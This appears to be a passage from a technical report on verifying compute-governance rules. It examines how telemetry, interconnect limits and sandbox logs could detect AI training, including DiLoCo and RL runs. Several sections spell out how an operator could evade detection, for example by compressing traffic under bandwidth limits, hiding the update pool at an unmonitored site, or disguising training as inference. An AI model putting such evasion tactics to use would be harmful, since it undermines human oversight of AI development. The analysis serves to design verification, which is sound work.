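Better training methods could weaken both the signature and the limit. The best-known is DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each of *M* groups of chips holds a full copy of the model and trains it alone for *H* steps. The groups then average how far their weights have moved:

Δ = (1/*M*) × Σ (*θ*₀ − *θ*ₘ)

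Here *θ*₀ is the weights all groups started from, and *θ*ₘ is the weights group *m* has reached. Every group uses Δ to update the shared weights and starts again from the result. Since the groups communicate once every *H* steps instead of at every step, traffic falls by a factor of about *H*.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried this on their two servers with *H* set to 500. Total traffic fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The link was idle most of the time, with occasional spikes of 150 to 200 MB a second. Their monitor still detected the run easily because the spikes were more than 10,000 times the normal serving traffic.

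However, they tested only a basic version of DiLoCo, and a determined operator could send less data. The ordinary run would have needed about an hour and a half to send its 10 TB at 2 GB a second. Sending the DiLoCo run's 100 GB at a steady 1 MB a second would take 28 hours, so the limit would slow the run about twentyfold. If the operator also compressed the data a hundredfold, sending it would take 17 minutes. The limit would then hardly slow the run, and the total of 1 GB would be too small to set off the hourly alert.

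In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) divided the model into fragments and sent one at a time while training continued, which flattens the spikes in network traffic. They also compressed each transmitted number to four bits. In their simulations, a model with 100 billion parameters needed between 1 and 5 gigabits a second to keep its chips computing 95% of the time, compared with 300 for ordinary training. Even one gigabit a second is 125 times the limit that Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose.

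Google's newest version lets the groups run at different speeds without waiting for one another. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) sent one of 24 fragments at every step and matched the quality of ordinary training for models of up to nine billion parameters. Compression has also improved. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) describes Covenant-72B, a distributed training run that compressed its gradients 146-fold with negligible loss of quality and spent 94.5% of its time computing.

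But combining the separate groups' work gives a worse result than ordinary training would, which is the problem that *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) starts from. Rahman built a simulator to estimate the total cost for an operator who trains at many small sites, each with the computing power of at most 16 H100s and an ordinary internet connection of 100 megabits a second. A run of 10^25 operations would take 34 sites and $31 million of hardware, about three times as much as the hardware for a single large site. The resulting model would be only about as good as one from a well-designed central run of 6.4 × 10^24 operations, because each site can hold only a fairly small model. A run of 10^26 operations would take 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion.

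Rahman's sites have connections a hundred times faster than Scher and Thiergart's limit allows, so his result doesn't show that an operator could train through such a limit. Scher and Thiergart had also allowed for better methods by assuming that a cheater could synchronize a hundred times less often and send a hundred times less data each time. That reduces Llama's training traffic from 131 GB to 13 MB a second, and they set their limit about a hundred times below that. But it also reduces the ratio of training traffic to inference traffic from 1.5 million to about 150 for Llama, and to about 20 for DeepSeek R1.

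An operator could also wait longer between exchanges. In Rahman's simulator, this multiplies the run's efficiency by

*η* = 1 − *α* log₁₀ *H*

where *α* is about 0.05 for a model with 250 billion parameters. Raising *H* from 19 to 1,900 would cut the traffic a hundredfold, enough to bring Rahman's runs under Scher and Thiergart's limit, while lowering *η* only from 0.94 to 0.84. It is doubtful that the formula holds that far. Scher and Thiergart cite an experiment with a 1.1-billion-parameter model in which DiLoCo did almost as well as ordinary training with *H* at 125 but less well at 500.

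*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes a warning that the usefulness of networking restrictions is "increasingly questionable". That seems right for a permanent ban, since each improvement in compression lets training run on less bandwidth. A limit might still work for a pause of a year or two, especially against models too big for one pod. DiLoCo requires every group of chips to hold a full copy of the model and its optimizer data, and Douillard and colleagues put the total at five thirds of what ordinary training stores. Lucid Computing calculates that one copy of a model with 60 trillion parameters would need the memory of 36 to 71 racks.

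The operator could instead divide the model's layers among the pods, which is called pipeline parallelism. The pods must then send intermediate results for every token. Scher and Thiergart calculate that under their limit, such a run would process 12.5 tokens a second, or 1,250 with hundredfold compression. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B at about 2.6 million tokens a second.

Training that fits inside one pod is a harder problem because the limit doesn't affect it. Lucid Computing's 72-GPU rack has 13.5 TB of fast memory and could perform about 2.9 × 10^17 training operations a second. DeepSeek V3, the base model for R1, needs 10.7 TB at 16 bytes per parameter, and its training took 3.3 × 10^24 operations. In theory, one rack could repeat that training in a little over four months without sending gradients outside the rack. Lucid Computing explicitly excludes such runs from its claims. Smaller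 pods would make them slower or impossible, but would also make large models less efficient to serve.

### Serving that resembles training

The low figures for inference traffic apply between complete copies of a model. Within one copy, serving can produce traffic on a similar scale to training. DeepSeek R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, and operators often place its experts on different GPUs (expert parallelism). In 58 of the model's layers, the software sends each token's data to eight experts and collects the results. Based on the model's published dimensions, this traffic can total 10 MB per token. At the 10,000 tokens a second assumed earlier, each GPU would send and receive about 100 GB a second, compared with the 270 GB estimated for training.

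A verifier who measured the wrong link could therefore mistake ordinary serving for training. To avoid this, the verifier has to know which GPUs make up one copy of the model and put the limit around all of them. A larger copy allows a larger training run to fit inside the limit.

Some operators also process prompts on one set of GPUs and generate the answers on another, as Wang and colleagues did in some of their tests. The first set must send its cache to the second. For Llama 3 70B, at 0.33 MB per token and 2,860 tokens a second, each GPU that processes prompts sends about 940 MB a second. That is nearly half the traffic of the training runs in the two-node experiment, which didn't include this kind of serving. The direction of the traffic would help distinguish this serving from training, because the cache travels one way while gradients travel both ways in similar amounts.

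Loading a model also sends a large amount of data one way. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model would take 39 hours to load at 1 MB a second, and Llama 3.1 405B would take 75 days under Scher and Thiergart's tighter limit. They suggest allowing full speed occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. An operator using DiLoCo could synchronize during each of these periods. At ten seconds a step, the groups would train separately for about 17,000 steps between synchronizations, far more than the 500 in the experiment, so this would probably work badly. Allowing full speed only for incoming data would prevent it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest passing the weights through a server that the verifier trusts, which could check them first.

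Long prompts make serving harder to distinguish from training using a chip's own counters, because power and tensor-core activity are high in both. Suppose a law firm sends contracts of 100,000 tokens and asks for one-paragraph summaries. Two of the accelerators in the earlier example would spend about 18 seconds reading each contract, multiplying matrices the whole time. Writing the summaries would add little work if the accelerators wrote many at once. Wang and colleagues found that long prompts hold a GPU at its power limit and produce the smallest swings in power.

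The law firm's job still has no gradients to exchange and no optimizer update. A training job small enough for one accelerator doesn't exchange gradients either, so the verifier would have to tell the two apart by finding traces of the backward pass or the optimizer update in the chip's readings.

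## What reinforcement-learning training looks like from the hardware

RL training is harder for a verifier to recognize because most of the work is inference. Depending on how the operator arranges the chips, the weight updates may take up a small share of the time or of the chips.

### One step of RL training

*RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) describes several RL runs by the analyst firm SemiAnalysis. One run trained Qwen3-235B, a Chinese open-weight model, on software tasks. Each step used 32 problems with 16 rollouts per problem, for a total of 512 rollouts per step.

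The rollouts then need scores. For coding tasks, a program runs each rollout's code against a set of tests, mostly on ordinary processors. Tasks without a clear right answer may need a second model to score the rollouts, which adds inference.

Most open-weight models use some variant of a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each rollout with the others for the same problem:

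*A* = (*r* − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *r* is the rollout's score, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in its group. The advantage *A* sets how strongly the update pushes the model towards or away from that rollout. If 4 of the 16 rollouts pass and score 1 while the other 12 score 0, each passing rollout gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. If all 16 get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, although generating the rollouts took just as much computing. In another of the SemiAnalysis runs, this happened with 55% of the problems because they were too easy.

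The accelerators then update the model. They run the finished rollouts through it to calculate how likely it was to write each token, then train on the same text with the usual forward pass, backward pass and optimizer update. The new weights go to the chips that generate text, and the next step begins.

*RL in the Wild* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied RL runs from the development of commercial-scale models and found that a full step often takes minutes and sometimes more than an hour. Other kinds of language-model training usually complete a step in a few seconds.

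### What each phase demands of a chip

Rollouts consist mostly of decoding, which leaves a chip's arithmetic units idle while data arrives from memory. *CTRL* (Yang, Li and Wen, 2026) found that the tensor cores on H100s were active 10% of the time during rollouts and 56% during the update. On RTX 4090s, which are consumer cards, they were active 3% of the time during rollouts. A verifier who can read NVIDIA's tensor-core counter should therefore see a clear difference between the two phases. But ordinary serving produces the same low reading as rollouts when it is mostly writing answers.

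Rollouts vary greatly in length. In a mathematics task that Zhou and colleagues studied, the median rollout had 8,388 tokens, a tenth had more than 18,500, and the longest had about 32,000. At 20 milliseconds per token, the speed quoted earlier for DeepSeek R1, the median rollout would take under three minutes and the longest almost eleven. If the update has to wait for the last rollout, the chips that finish early sit idle.

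This waste is large in practice. *History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that when 64 GPUs trained a model with 32 billion parameters, the first GPU to finish sat idle for about 76% of the rollout phase. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that waiting for the slowest worker took up half of all GPU time in a similar run.

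The update needs at least three times as much arithmetic per token as the rollouts did. It is still much faster because the text already exists, so the chips can process all its tokens in parallel.

The weight transfer is a short burst. Each copy of a 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 GB of new weights after every update. In one comparison, Yang and colleagues measured how long a 14-billion-parameter model on four H100s took to switch to new weights. It took 5.8 seconds with a widely used RL program and 1.2 seconds with their own system. Readings taken every 30 seconds, the default for NVIDIA's standard exporter, could easily miss such a short transfer.

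### How much of the time goes to rollouts

Published figures for the share of training time spent on rollouts range from about a third to nearly all of it. The lower figures include measurements of the first 60 steps of two training runs, reported in the survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026).

| Measured by | Task | Response length in tokens | Share of time in rollouts |
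|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Mathematics | Up to 16,000 | 91% |
| He and colleagues | Code | Up to 16,000 | 84% |
| He and colleagues | Longer responses | Up to 32,000 or more | Over 95% |
| Cheng and colleagues | Typical post-training jobs | Varied | 70–80% |
| Yang and colleagues | Mathematics, with long reasoning | 8,516 on average | 55% |
| Yang and colleagues | Short programming problems | 70 on average | 32% |
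| Gholipour and colleagues | Production-style requests | Shorter | 49% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | The same, with long reasoning | Longer | 58% |

Gholipour and colleagues attribute their low figures to short responses. This is probably part of the explanation, since their figure rises when responses get longer. Timing may also matter. In the 64-GPU run that He and colleagues monitored, the average response grew from about 1,000 tokens to 10,000 over 320 steps, so measurements from the first 60 steps of a run may understate the share later on.

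Response length doesn't fully explain how much of the time rollouts take. In Yang and colleagues' study, mathematics responses averaged 8,516 tokens, with the same 16,000-token limit that He and colleagues used, yet rollouts took only 55% of the time. The number of chips is a likely reason, since Yang and colleagues used four GPUs. Extra GPUs shorten the update almost proportionally, but they do little to speed up a single long answer because the model has to generate it one token at a time. Cheng and colleagues found that doubling the GPUs for rollouts made the whole run only 1.2 to 1.3 times faster.

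A made-up example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose the longest rollout takes 640 seconds however many GPUs there are, and the update takes 600 seconds on four GPUs. Rollouts then take 52% of the time. On 64 GPUs, the update would ideally take 38 seconds, raising the rollouts' share to 94%. If this is right, the large runs that matter most to a verifier will tend to look more like inference than the small ones that researchers can afford to record.

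### Clocks, power and memory

Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026), in *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, studied RL runs at NVIDIA on up to 80 H100s. By default, the GPUs ran near their peak clock speed of 1,980 MHz through every phase, even while waiting for other GPUs, so the clock counter would look much the same throughout the step.

Waiting GPUs also use a fair amount of power. In runs with separate pools of H100s for rollouts and updates, lowering the clock speed of only the waiting GPUs, while the working ones stayed at their peak, apparently reduced energy use by 8 to 13%. A waiting GPU may therefore be harder to identify from its power draw than one might expect.

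Saving energy by changing GPU clock speeds could make the phases easier to see. Sharma and colleagues built a controller that picks a separate clock speed for each phase, which cut energy per training token by up to 16.9%. In one run where generation and training shared the same chips, it settled on 1,830 MHz for generation and 1,425 MHz for training. When the two jobs ran on separate pools of GPUs, it could drop a waiting GPU to 345 MHz. Software can read the clock speed once a second, so using such a controller would expose the phases of RL training in telemetry. Energy bills may be large enough to encourage operators to use one. Sharma and colleagues cite an estimate that post-training Olmo 3 32B, an open model, to reason took 17 times as much energy as producing its instruction-following version, largely because of the rollouts.

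Memory use depends heavily on the software. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, the training state for an 8-billion-parameter model takes 30.5 GiB on each of four GPUs, and the weights for generating text bring this to 38.1 GiB. A program that alternates between generating text and training may free the generation cache during each update and reserve it again afterwards. Reported memory use might then rise and fall once per step, whereas on a typical server it stays flat.

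Yang and colleagues' system removes most of that clue. It keeps the optimizer's data in the host computer's memory and loads the model's layers onto the GPU a few at a time. With a 14-billion-parameter model on H100s, the training job used 5.4 GiB of each GPU's memory, and the cache for the rollouts used 44.7 GiB. The host's CPU also runs the optimizer update, the part of training that Gargiulo and Kulp found most recognizable in a GPU's current. Yang and colleagues designed the system for speed, and the loss of that signal is a side effect.

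### Three layouts and a fourth

Sharma and colleagues compare three ways of dividing the work among chips, which differ in where a training signature would appear. Yang and colleagues' system divides the work in a fourth way.

| Layout | Chips that do training work | When |
|---|---|---|
| Both jobs take turns on the same chips | All | During the update, for roughly 5 to 45% of each step |
| Separate pools in lockstep | Only the updating pool | In bursts, with a wait for each new set of rollouts |
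| Separate pools working asynchronously | Only the updating pool | Much of the time, with gaps when rollouts run short |
| Both jobs run on every chip at once | All | Alongside text generation for much of the step |

Taking turns is probably the easiest layout to detect. Suppose a step takes ten minutes, one of which is the update, and a detector examines 30-second windows. Two of the 20 windows in each step contain training. A detector that catches both would raise 288 true flags per GPU per day. With Rahman and Tajdari's false-alarm rate of about 3%, it would also raise about 78 false ones, for a total of about 366, compared with about 86 for a GPU that only serves customers. The true flags would also occur at the same time on every GPU, whereas most false ones would presumably be scattered.

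Zhou and colleagues' main examples used this layout, with 128 and 256 GPUs training models of 235 billion parameters. It suits an operator who doesn't want one group of chips to wait for another, but every chip still has to wait for the longest rollout to finish.

In the lockstep layout, one pool of chips generates a complete set of rollouts while the other is idle, and then the first pool is idle while the second trains on them. Chips in the first pool never run a backward pass, so their readings show decoding, followed by a pause and the arrival of new weights. Readings from the second pool show bursts of training separated by idle periods.

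In the asynchronous layout, one pool keeps generating rollouts while the other trains on rollouts from a slightly older version of the model. The operator limits how old the rollouts may be, because stale ones can make training unstable. Some systems finish their current rollouts before loading new weights. Others stop in the middle of a rollout, load the weights, rebuild the cache and continue.

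Chen and colleagues consider lockstep too wasteful for large runs and describe the stop-and-continue method as the standard in open-source RL training. Even operators with nothing to hide therefore have an efficiency reason to use a layout in which most chips may never do any training.

The fourth layout puts some training on every chip. When Yang and colleagues ran both jobs together on H100s, the tensor cores were active 51% of the time, close to the 56% for the update alone. That should at least look different from pure decoding, though a service that processes many long prompts might also reach a similar figure. On the workloads they tested, their system was 1.11 to 2.24 times as fast as the better of two asynchronous alternatives, so operators may adopt it for ordinary commercial reasons.

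### A cluster that looks 90% like inference

Suppose an operator has 1,000 GPUs in separate pools, with 900 generating rollouts and 100 updating the model. A perfect detector that examines one chip at a time would label 900 chips as inference and 100 as training. A verifier relying on those labels would count only 100 of the chips as training, although all 1,000 are working on a single training run.

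This split is hypothetical and more lopsided than the published ones. In Chen and colleagues' runs, between a third and three quarters of the GPUs generated text. In Sharma and colleagues' separate pools, it was between a fifth and a third, probably in part because they limited most responses to 4,096 or 8,192 tokens. However, if rollouts take 91% of the time when the jobs take turns, as in He and colleagues' mathematics run, about ten generating GPUs for each updating one would keep both pools busy. (This assumes that both jobs speed up in proportion to the number of GPUs, which is too generous to the rollouts.)

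In Chen and colleagues' runs, the GPUs that update the model spent 30 to 74% of their time waiting for rollouts. If the 100 updating GPUs wait half the time, only 5% of the cluster's chip-hours contain any training.

Whether this is a problem depends on the rule. Under a complete ban on training, 100 correctly flagged chips are enough to prove a violation. But if the rule limits the size of a run, the verifier could badly underestimate it. Over 90 days, the cluster has 2.16 million chip-hours, and the detector would count at most 216,000 of them as training. A verifier who added up the flagged hours would estimate the run at no more than a tenth of its real size, and the operator could report the remaining hours as serving customers.

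The worst case for the verifier is an updating pool at a site that nobody monitors. The 900 monitored GPUs would then run only inference, so even a perfect detector would never raise an alarm. The hidden site would need only a tenth of the run's chips. It would still have to send new weights to the monitored site after each update, which for a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 19 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. An operator could probably tolerate that delay if the training steps were long.

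### What could give the whole cluster away

A verifier with readings from many chips could look for connections between them. The most promising sign is probably the repeated weight transfer. If each copy of the 70-billion-parameter model runs on four GPUs, the 900 generating GPUs hold 225 copies, and each update delivers 31.5 TB of weights. With a ten-minute step, there would be 144 updates a day. An ordinary service also loads weights when it starts a new server or switches to a new model, but its operator has little reason to replace the same model's weights on every server every ten minutes.

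An operator who trains only LoRA weights would send much less data. If those weights were 1% of the full size, each copy would need 1.4 GB per update, and the total would be 315 GB. That is still far more than text answers require, but it could be harder to distinguish from other internal traffic.

The interconnect limits from the previous section affect the two directions very differently. At two bytes per token, 512 rollouts of 10,000 tokens each come to about 10 MB, which would take ten seconds to send under a limit of 1 MB a second. Sending the new weights would take 39 hours, or 23 minutes with LoRA. The limit would therefore slow RL training drastically if the two pools were in different pods and the operator updated all the weights.

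Allowing full speed for incoming data would still slow DiLoCo, but it would no longer hinder RL split across pods, because a generating pod only needs to receive weights and send out text slowly. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's trusted server for loading weights looks more useful here, because it could record how often a pod receives a new version. None of these measures would stop an RL run whose generating and training pools fit inside one pod.

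Coordinated pauses are a second possible sign. When the generating chips stop to load new weights and then rebuild their caches, they have to reprocess all the unfinished text. A verifier might see decoding stop across the pool, data arrive, and then a burst of arithmetic with no new prompts from outside. Customer traffic doesn't normally produce that pattern. In lockstep layouts, the load on the pool would also start high, since the rollouts begin together, and fall as they finish one by one.

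These pauses don't have to be coordinated, though. In He and colleagues' system, the new weights are held in each host computer's memory, and each generating worker loads them when it is ready for its next batch. This design is meant to avoid idle time, but it would also blur the pattern that the verifier was looking for, even though it wasn't intended to hide it.

A third sign is that the outputs stay inside the building. A commercial service sends its answers to users, while rollouts go to a scoring program and then to the updating pool. Chen and colleagues even discarded 60% of the rollouts they started in their first run, mostly because of the long wait for slow ones. If a verifier could estimate how many tokens a cluster generated and measure how many left the building, a large gap would suggest internal use.

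Text that a model generates but doesn't send to users can have many legitimate internal uses, such as testing the model, helping the company's own programmers or writing training data for a permitted project. An operator can also do reinforcement learning on conversations with real customers, sending every answer to a user and keeping a copy to update the model.

The weight transfers seem the hardest of these signs to explain away, since text generation for RL needs fresh weights. But these signs are inferred from how RL systems work, and none of the RL papers above uses transfers, pauses or retained outputs to identify a training run.

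### No RL runs in the detectors' test data

Four of the main detector studies from 2026 don't fill this gap either. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 867 training runs: 180 of ordinary supervised training, 224 spread over several GPUs, 42 with LoRA and 421 with some form of disguise. None is an RL run. The largest machines had eight GPUs. The inference recordings include no service with many simultaneous users, which is the ordinary work that rollouts would most resemble.

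The tested workload closest to RL training was training diluted with up to 20 times as much inference. The detector caught this disguise 87% of the time on average without having been trained on it. That is mildly encouraging for detecting RL training on chips that alternate between training and inference. But the disguise mixes the two closely together, while RL training separates them by minutes or puts them on different chips.

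Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings contain no decoding, so nothing in them resembles a rollout. The update phase of RL training may also look different from the three kinds of fine-tuning they recorded, which all used sequences of 512 tokens. In one of Zhou and colleagues' runs, training speed varied from 0.8 tokens per GPU per second with sequences of 435 tokens to 341 with sequences of 31,280 tokens.

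Kimpson's experiment most resembled the layout in which generation and training take turns on the same chip. He inserted training episodes of five seconds to four minutes into declared decoding on a single GPU, and his monitor detected all 188 that he scored. An RL update on a shared chip could well last that long, so a monitor of this kind might catch it. But his model had only 168 million parameters, and the training was unrelated to the text that the GPU had just generated. He also didn't test a layout with separate pools of chips for generation and training. On a chip that only generates rollouts, such a monitor would record only decoding, which is what the operator declared.

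Kimpson and colleagues simulated training, fine-tuning and inference for a whole data centre, but did not model RL. Their method searches five-minute recordings for a cycle that repeats between 0.3 and 1.7 times a second. A ten-minute RL step is twice as long as the recording. The method might still detect the shorter cycles within an update if the chips running the update draw enough of the building's power to stand out from those generating text.

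The studies therefore leave two questions open. One is whether a detector built on ordinary training would recognize an RL update, which seems likely but is untested. The other is whether anything distinguishes chips that generate rollouts from chips that serve customers. On a single chip, there may be no difference. To look for one across a cluster, researchers would need simultaneous readings from all the pools of a real RL run, and the same from a busy commercial service, but none of the four datasets contains either.

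## Sandboxed environments as a sign of agent training

Chips that generate rollouts may look the same as chips that serve customers, but training an agent, a model that can take actions such as running commands and editing files, also uses other machines. During RL training, each of the agent's attempts usually runs in its own sandbox, and a verifier might notice these sandboxes even if it can't identify the training from the accelerators.

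### One attempt at a coding task

Suppose a model's task is to fix a calendar program that puts leap-day birthdays in the wrong month. The developer has the program's code from before the bug was fixed, a description of the problem, and tests that pass only once the bug is gone. An image holds this code and all the other software the task needs. A sandbox service starts a container (a lightweight isolated environment) from the image. In the container, the model reads files, runs the program, changes a few lines and tries again, often over dozens of turns.

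In Amazon's system, described in *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the training software then extracts the agent's changes and applies them in a second, clean sandbox, where the tests run and produce the score. It deletes both sandboxes afterwards. Amazon's runs made eight attempts at each task, all from the same image. Each attempt needs a fresh copy because GRPO compares the attempts with one another, and files left over from another attempt would spoil the comparison.

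In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) timed 3,699 attempts by a coding agent in training. The average attempt took about 15 minutes. The agent's own work took 91% of that time, preparing the sandbox 2% and running the tests 4%.

### What happens outside the accelerators

Two companies have published figures from systems in daily use. Amazon's Sandman created 3.13 million sandboxes for 122 coding-agent training runs between 3 and 17 October 2026, or about 26,000 per run. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes DSec, a larger system run by the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

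| | Sandman | One unit of DSec |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes created | 3.13 million in two weeks | About 3 million a day |
| Most at once | 11,858 | About 380,000 |
| Busiest second | 132 requests | Over 5,000 created |
| Work behind these figures | Mainly coding-agent training | Training, evaluation and other uses |

Sandman's peak of 11,858 sandboxes came from an expansion after the 122 runs. Each of those sandboxes had 1/20 of the usual processor share and 1/64 of the usual memory.

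The 122 runs used about 21,400 GPU-hours, so they averaged 146 sandboxes per GPU-hour. About 60% of the sandboxes were for grading, since one attempt could need two grading sandboxes. Larger runs may need far more sandboxes in total. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes four weeks of RL on 10,500 GPUs with over 100 million rollouts, or about 3.6 million a day. If most rollouts needed a sandbox, that run would have occupied a whole unit of DSec.

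Demand for sandboxes is very uneven. In one group of Amazon's runs, requests averaged 1.8 a second but reached 132 a second when two runs started together. DSec's three million sandboxes a day average about 35 a second, but its busiest seconds reach over 140 times that rate. Deletions also come in waves. On a service that Amazon used before Sandman, requests to stop sandboxes reached about 117 a second when many rollouts ended together.

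Each new sandbox also needs its software. Amazon's machines took a median of 17.4 seconds to create a sandbox when they had to download the image and 4.1 seconds when they already had a copy. In one week, DSec's containers used 11,266 base images and 102,171 task-specific packages of code. Together with the files for its small virtual machines, these came to more than 130 TB, too much for one machine to hold. DSec therefore keeps images on shared storage and fetches only the parts that a program reads. In the images that Huang and colleagues sampled, programs read between 4 and 13% of the data.

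Processor load is a weaker sign of agent training than one would expect from the number of sandboxes, because sandboxes spend most of their time waiting for the model's next action. In the runs that Yan and colleagues sampled, waiting took up 74 to 91% of a sandbox's lifetime. About 90% of DSec's sandboxes used no more than 5% of the processor capacity they had requested.

The sandboxes don't have to be in the same building as the GPUs. DSec sends some of its work to rented cloud machines when its own are over 80% busy. It also keeps the software that controls each agent off the GPU machines, so that an interruption to the training job doesn't destroy hours of work. Yan and colleagues estimate that Amazon's sandboxes cost only 1.7 to 4.0% as much as the GPUs. A verifier who watches only the GPU building could miss all of this activity, and a registry of AI chips wouldn't help find the sandboxes,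 because they mostly run on ordinary processors.

### Training, evaluation and customers' agents

Even a verifier who finds millions of sandboxes can't conclude that the operator is training a model. Developers also use sandboxes to evaluate what finished models can do, and customers' agents run in them.

| Feature | Agent training | Capability evaluation | Customers' agents | Where a verifier would look |
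|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts at one task | Usually several, often again later in the run | One or several | Rare | Sandbox logs |
| New environment for each attempt | Usually | Usually | Less often, since users expect to keep their files | Sandbox logs, with hints from disk and network readings |
| Automatic score | Yes | Yes | Rare | Logs of the scoring software |
| Scores lead to a weight update | Yes | No | Usually not | Accelerator readings matched with logs |

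The first three features help to separate customers' agents from training and evaluation, but they barely separate training from evaluation. Huang and colleagues write that evaluation follows "a similar execution path" to training, except that the results are used to measure the model instead of changing it. Amazon made eight attempts per task both in training and when it evaluated some of its trained models.

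The screening that Du and colleagues ran before training is a good example of a false alarm. To find tasks of suitable difficulty, they had a model attempt 21,681 tasks four times each, and kept the 2,699 that it solved in one to three of the attempts. The model made about 87,000 attempts without any updates to its weights. Each of the main training runs then went through the 2,699 tasks three times with eight attempts per task, or about 65,000 attempts. The screening therefore probably used more sandboxes than any one of these runs.

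Repetition also varies across training systems. In one group of Amazon's runs, about 80% of repeat requests for an image came within ten seconds of the previous request for it. At DeepSeek, a typical container image was used for only three sandboxes in a job, and a typical virtual-machine image was used for one. DeepSeek's figures cover both training and evaluation, which may explain part of the difference.

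Customers' agents are hard to distinguish from agents in training using the processor readings of a single sandbox, because both show much the same pattern of long waits and short bursts. Park, Kondrashov and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems*, collected readings from about 100 agent sandboxes on a commercial platform and found spiky use. In their own controlled tests, the processors were idle more than 80% of the time. *AgentCgroup* (2026) reports bursts of one to two seconds in coding agents' sandboxes, with peaks up to 15.4 times the average.

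Network readings may be more useful here. Amazon currently blocks a sandbox's outgoing connections by default for coding tasks, and DeepSeek allows only the connections listed for each task. A customer's agent, by contrast, often has to reach websites, email or a company's databases. Thousands of sandboxes that make no outside connections would therefore suggest training or evaluation, but would not distinguish between the two.

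Readings from the host machines can show a wave of downloads, disk writes and short processor bursts, but not that eight sandboxes contain the same task or that a test produced a score. To establish those facts, the verifier needs records of the scores and the sandbox service's logs of which job requested which image and when. The operator writes those logs, so they are only as trustworthy as the operator's other records.

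### Matching scores to weight updates

The activity counts as training because of the remaining feature, a weight update that depends on the scores. Amazon's runs usually updated the model after every 32 scored attempts, in four groups of eight. In principle, a verifier with both sets of records could check whether the GPUs perform an optimizer update after every 32 scores.

In practice, the timing of sandbox activity and weight updates would match only loosely. Amazon's training is asynchronous, so the two don't alternate regularly. But the updates still depend on scored attempts, and in three of the four groups of Amazon's runs, waiting for these attempts took 65 to 78% of the time in each training step. If the sandboxes slowed down or failed, the updates should slow down soon afterwards, and a verifier could look for this effect during ordinary outages.

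The order of events could also help distinguish RL training from routine evaluation. A developer who is pretraining a model may evaluate it every few thousand steps, so a burst of sandboxes follows each new version. In RL training, the model is updated after the sandbox runs are scored. Telling the two apart requires accurate clocks and readings from the right GPUs, including any at another site. None of the sandbox papers tried to use this timing to detect training.

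### Four hard cases

Sandboxed environments are most useful for detecting the training of coding agents that practise in separate containers. Other kinds of training may not use sandboxes, or may use them for a different purpose.

RL on theorem proving is one example. The model writes a formal proof, and a proof checker (a program that verifies every step) scores it. Each check may be short and leave nothing worth keeping, and every task can use the same checker. DSec has a separate service for similar short tasks, such as marking solutions to programming exercises. It starts containers in advance and sends them one job after another. RL on theorem proving could do the same and run millions of attempts while creating very few containers. A verifier looking for bursts of container creation would miss it. That would be a serious gap under a ban on all RL training, but perhaps not under a ban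 on training autonomous agents.

A narrow design tool can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose an engineering company trains a model to design heat sinks. The model proposes a shape, a simulator calculates how well it cools a chip, and the score is used to update the weights. If each simulation runs in a new sandbox, all four features in the table are present, although the model can do nothing except design heat sinks. The simulator would probably keep its processors busy, while an agent's sandbox is mostly idle, so processor readings might distinguish the two. The variety of images could also help, since one simulator needs only one image. But a short list of images doesn't prove that the training is narrow, because Amazon's coding-agent runs used only 24 to 88 images each.

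A developer can train an agent by fine-tuning a model on recorded transcripts, without running sandboxes during training. In *SWE-MiniSandbox*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a larger model produce 5,000 successful transcripts of coding work, then fine-tuned smaller models on them. The transcripts already contained the commands and their results. The sandboxes ran earlier, while the larger model was producing the transcripts and no weights were changing. A developer could also use transcripts from another company.

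This method can provide much of an agent's skill. *CUA-Sandbox* (Yan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to use a computer, first on transcripts and then with RL. On a benchmark of desktop tasks, fine-tuning on transcripts raised the model's success rate from 15% to 22%, and RL then raised it to 26%. On a benchmark of web tasks, RL contributed more than fine-tuning on transcripts.

Developers can also score attempts without running tests. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge coding attempts. An agent trained by RL with this judge solved 3 percentage points more of a standard coding benchmark than one trained with scores from tests. If the agent still runs commands, this removes only the grading sandboxes, but those made up about 60% of all sandboxes in Amazon's runs.

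*SWE-World* (2026) removes the containers from the agent's work as well, replacing them with two models trained on recordings of agents working in real containers. One predicts how the environment would respond to each of the agent's commands, and the other predicts whether the tests would pass. This moves the work from ordinary processors to accelerators, where it is probably more inference. Yan, Jiao and colleagues argue that such simulations miss hidden details and side effects of real software, so the most demanding training may still need real sandboxes.

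### Form and purpose

These cases show that the form of training is separate from its purpose. The form is how the model learns, such as by making attempts and receiving automatic scores, while the purpose is the ability the developer wants, such as hacking into networks or designing heat sinks. Sandbox activity is evidence about form. Together with matching weight updates, it would be good evidence that an operator is doing RL on automatically scored tasks. Without the updates, it is better evidence that someone is running agents than training them.

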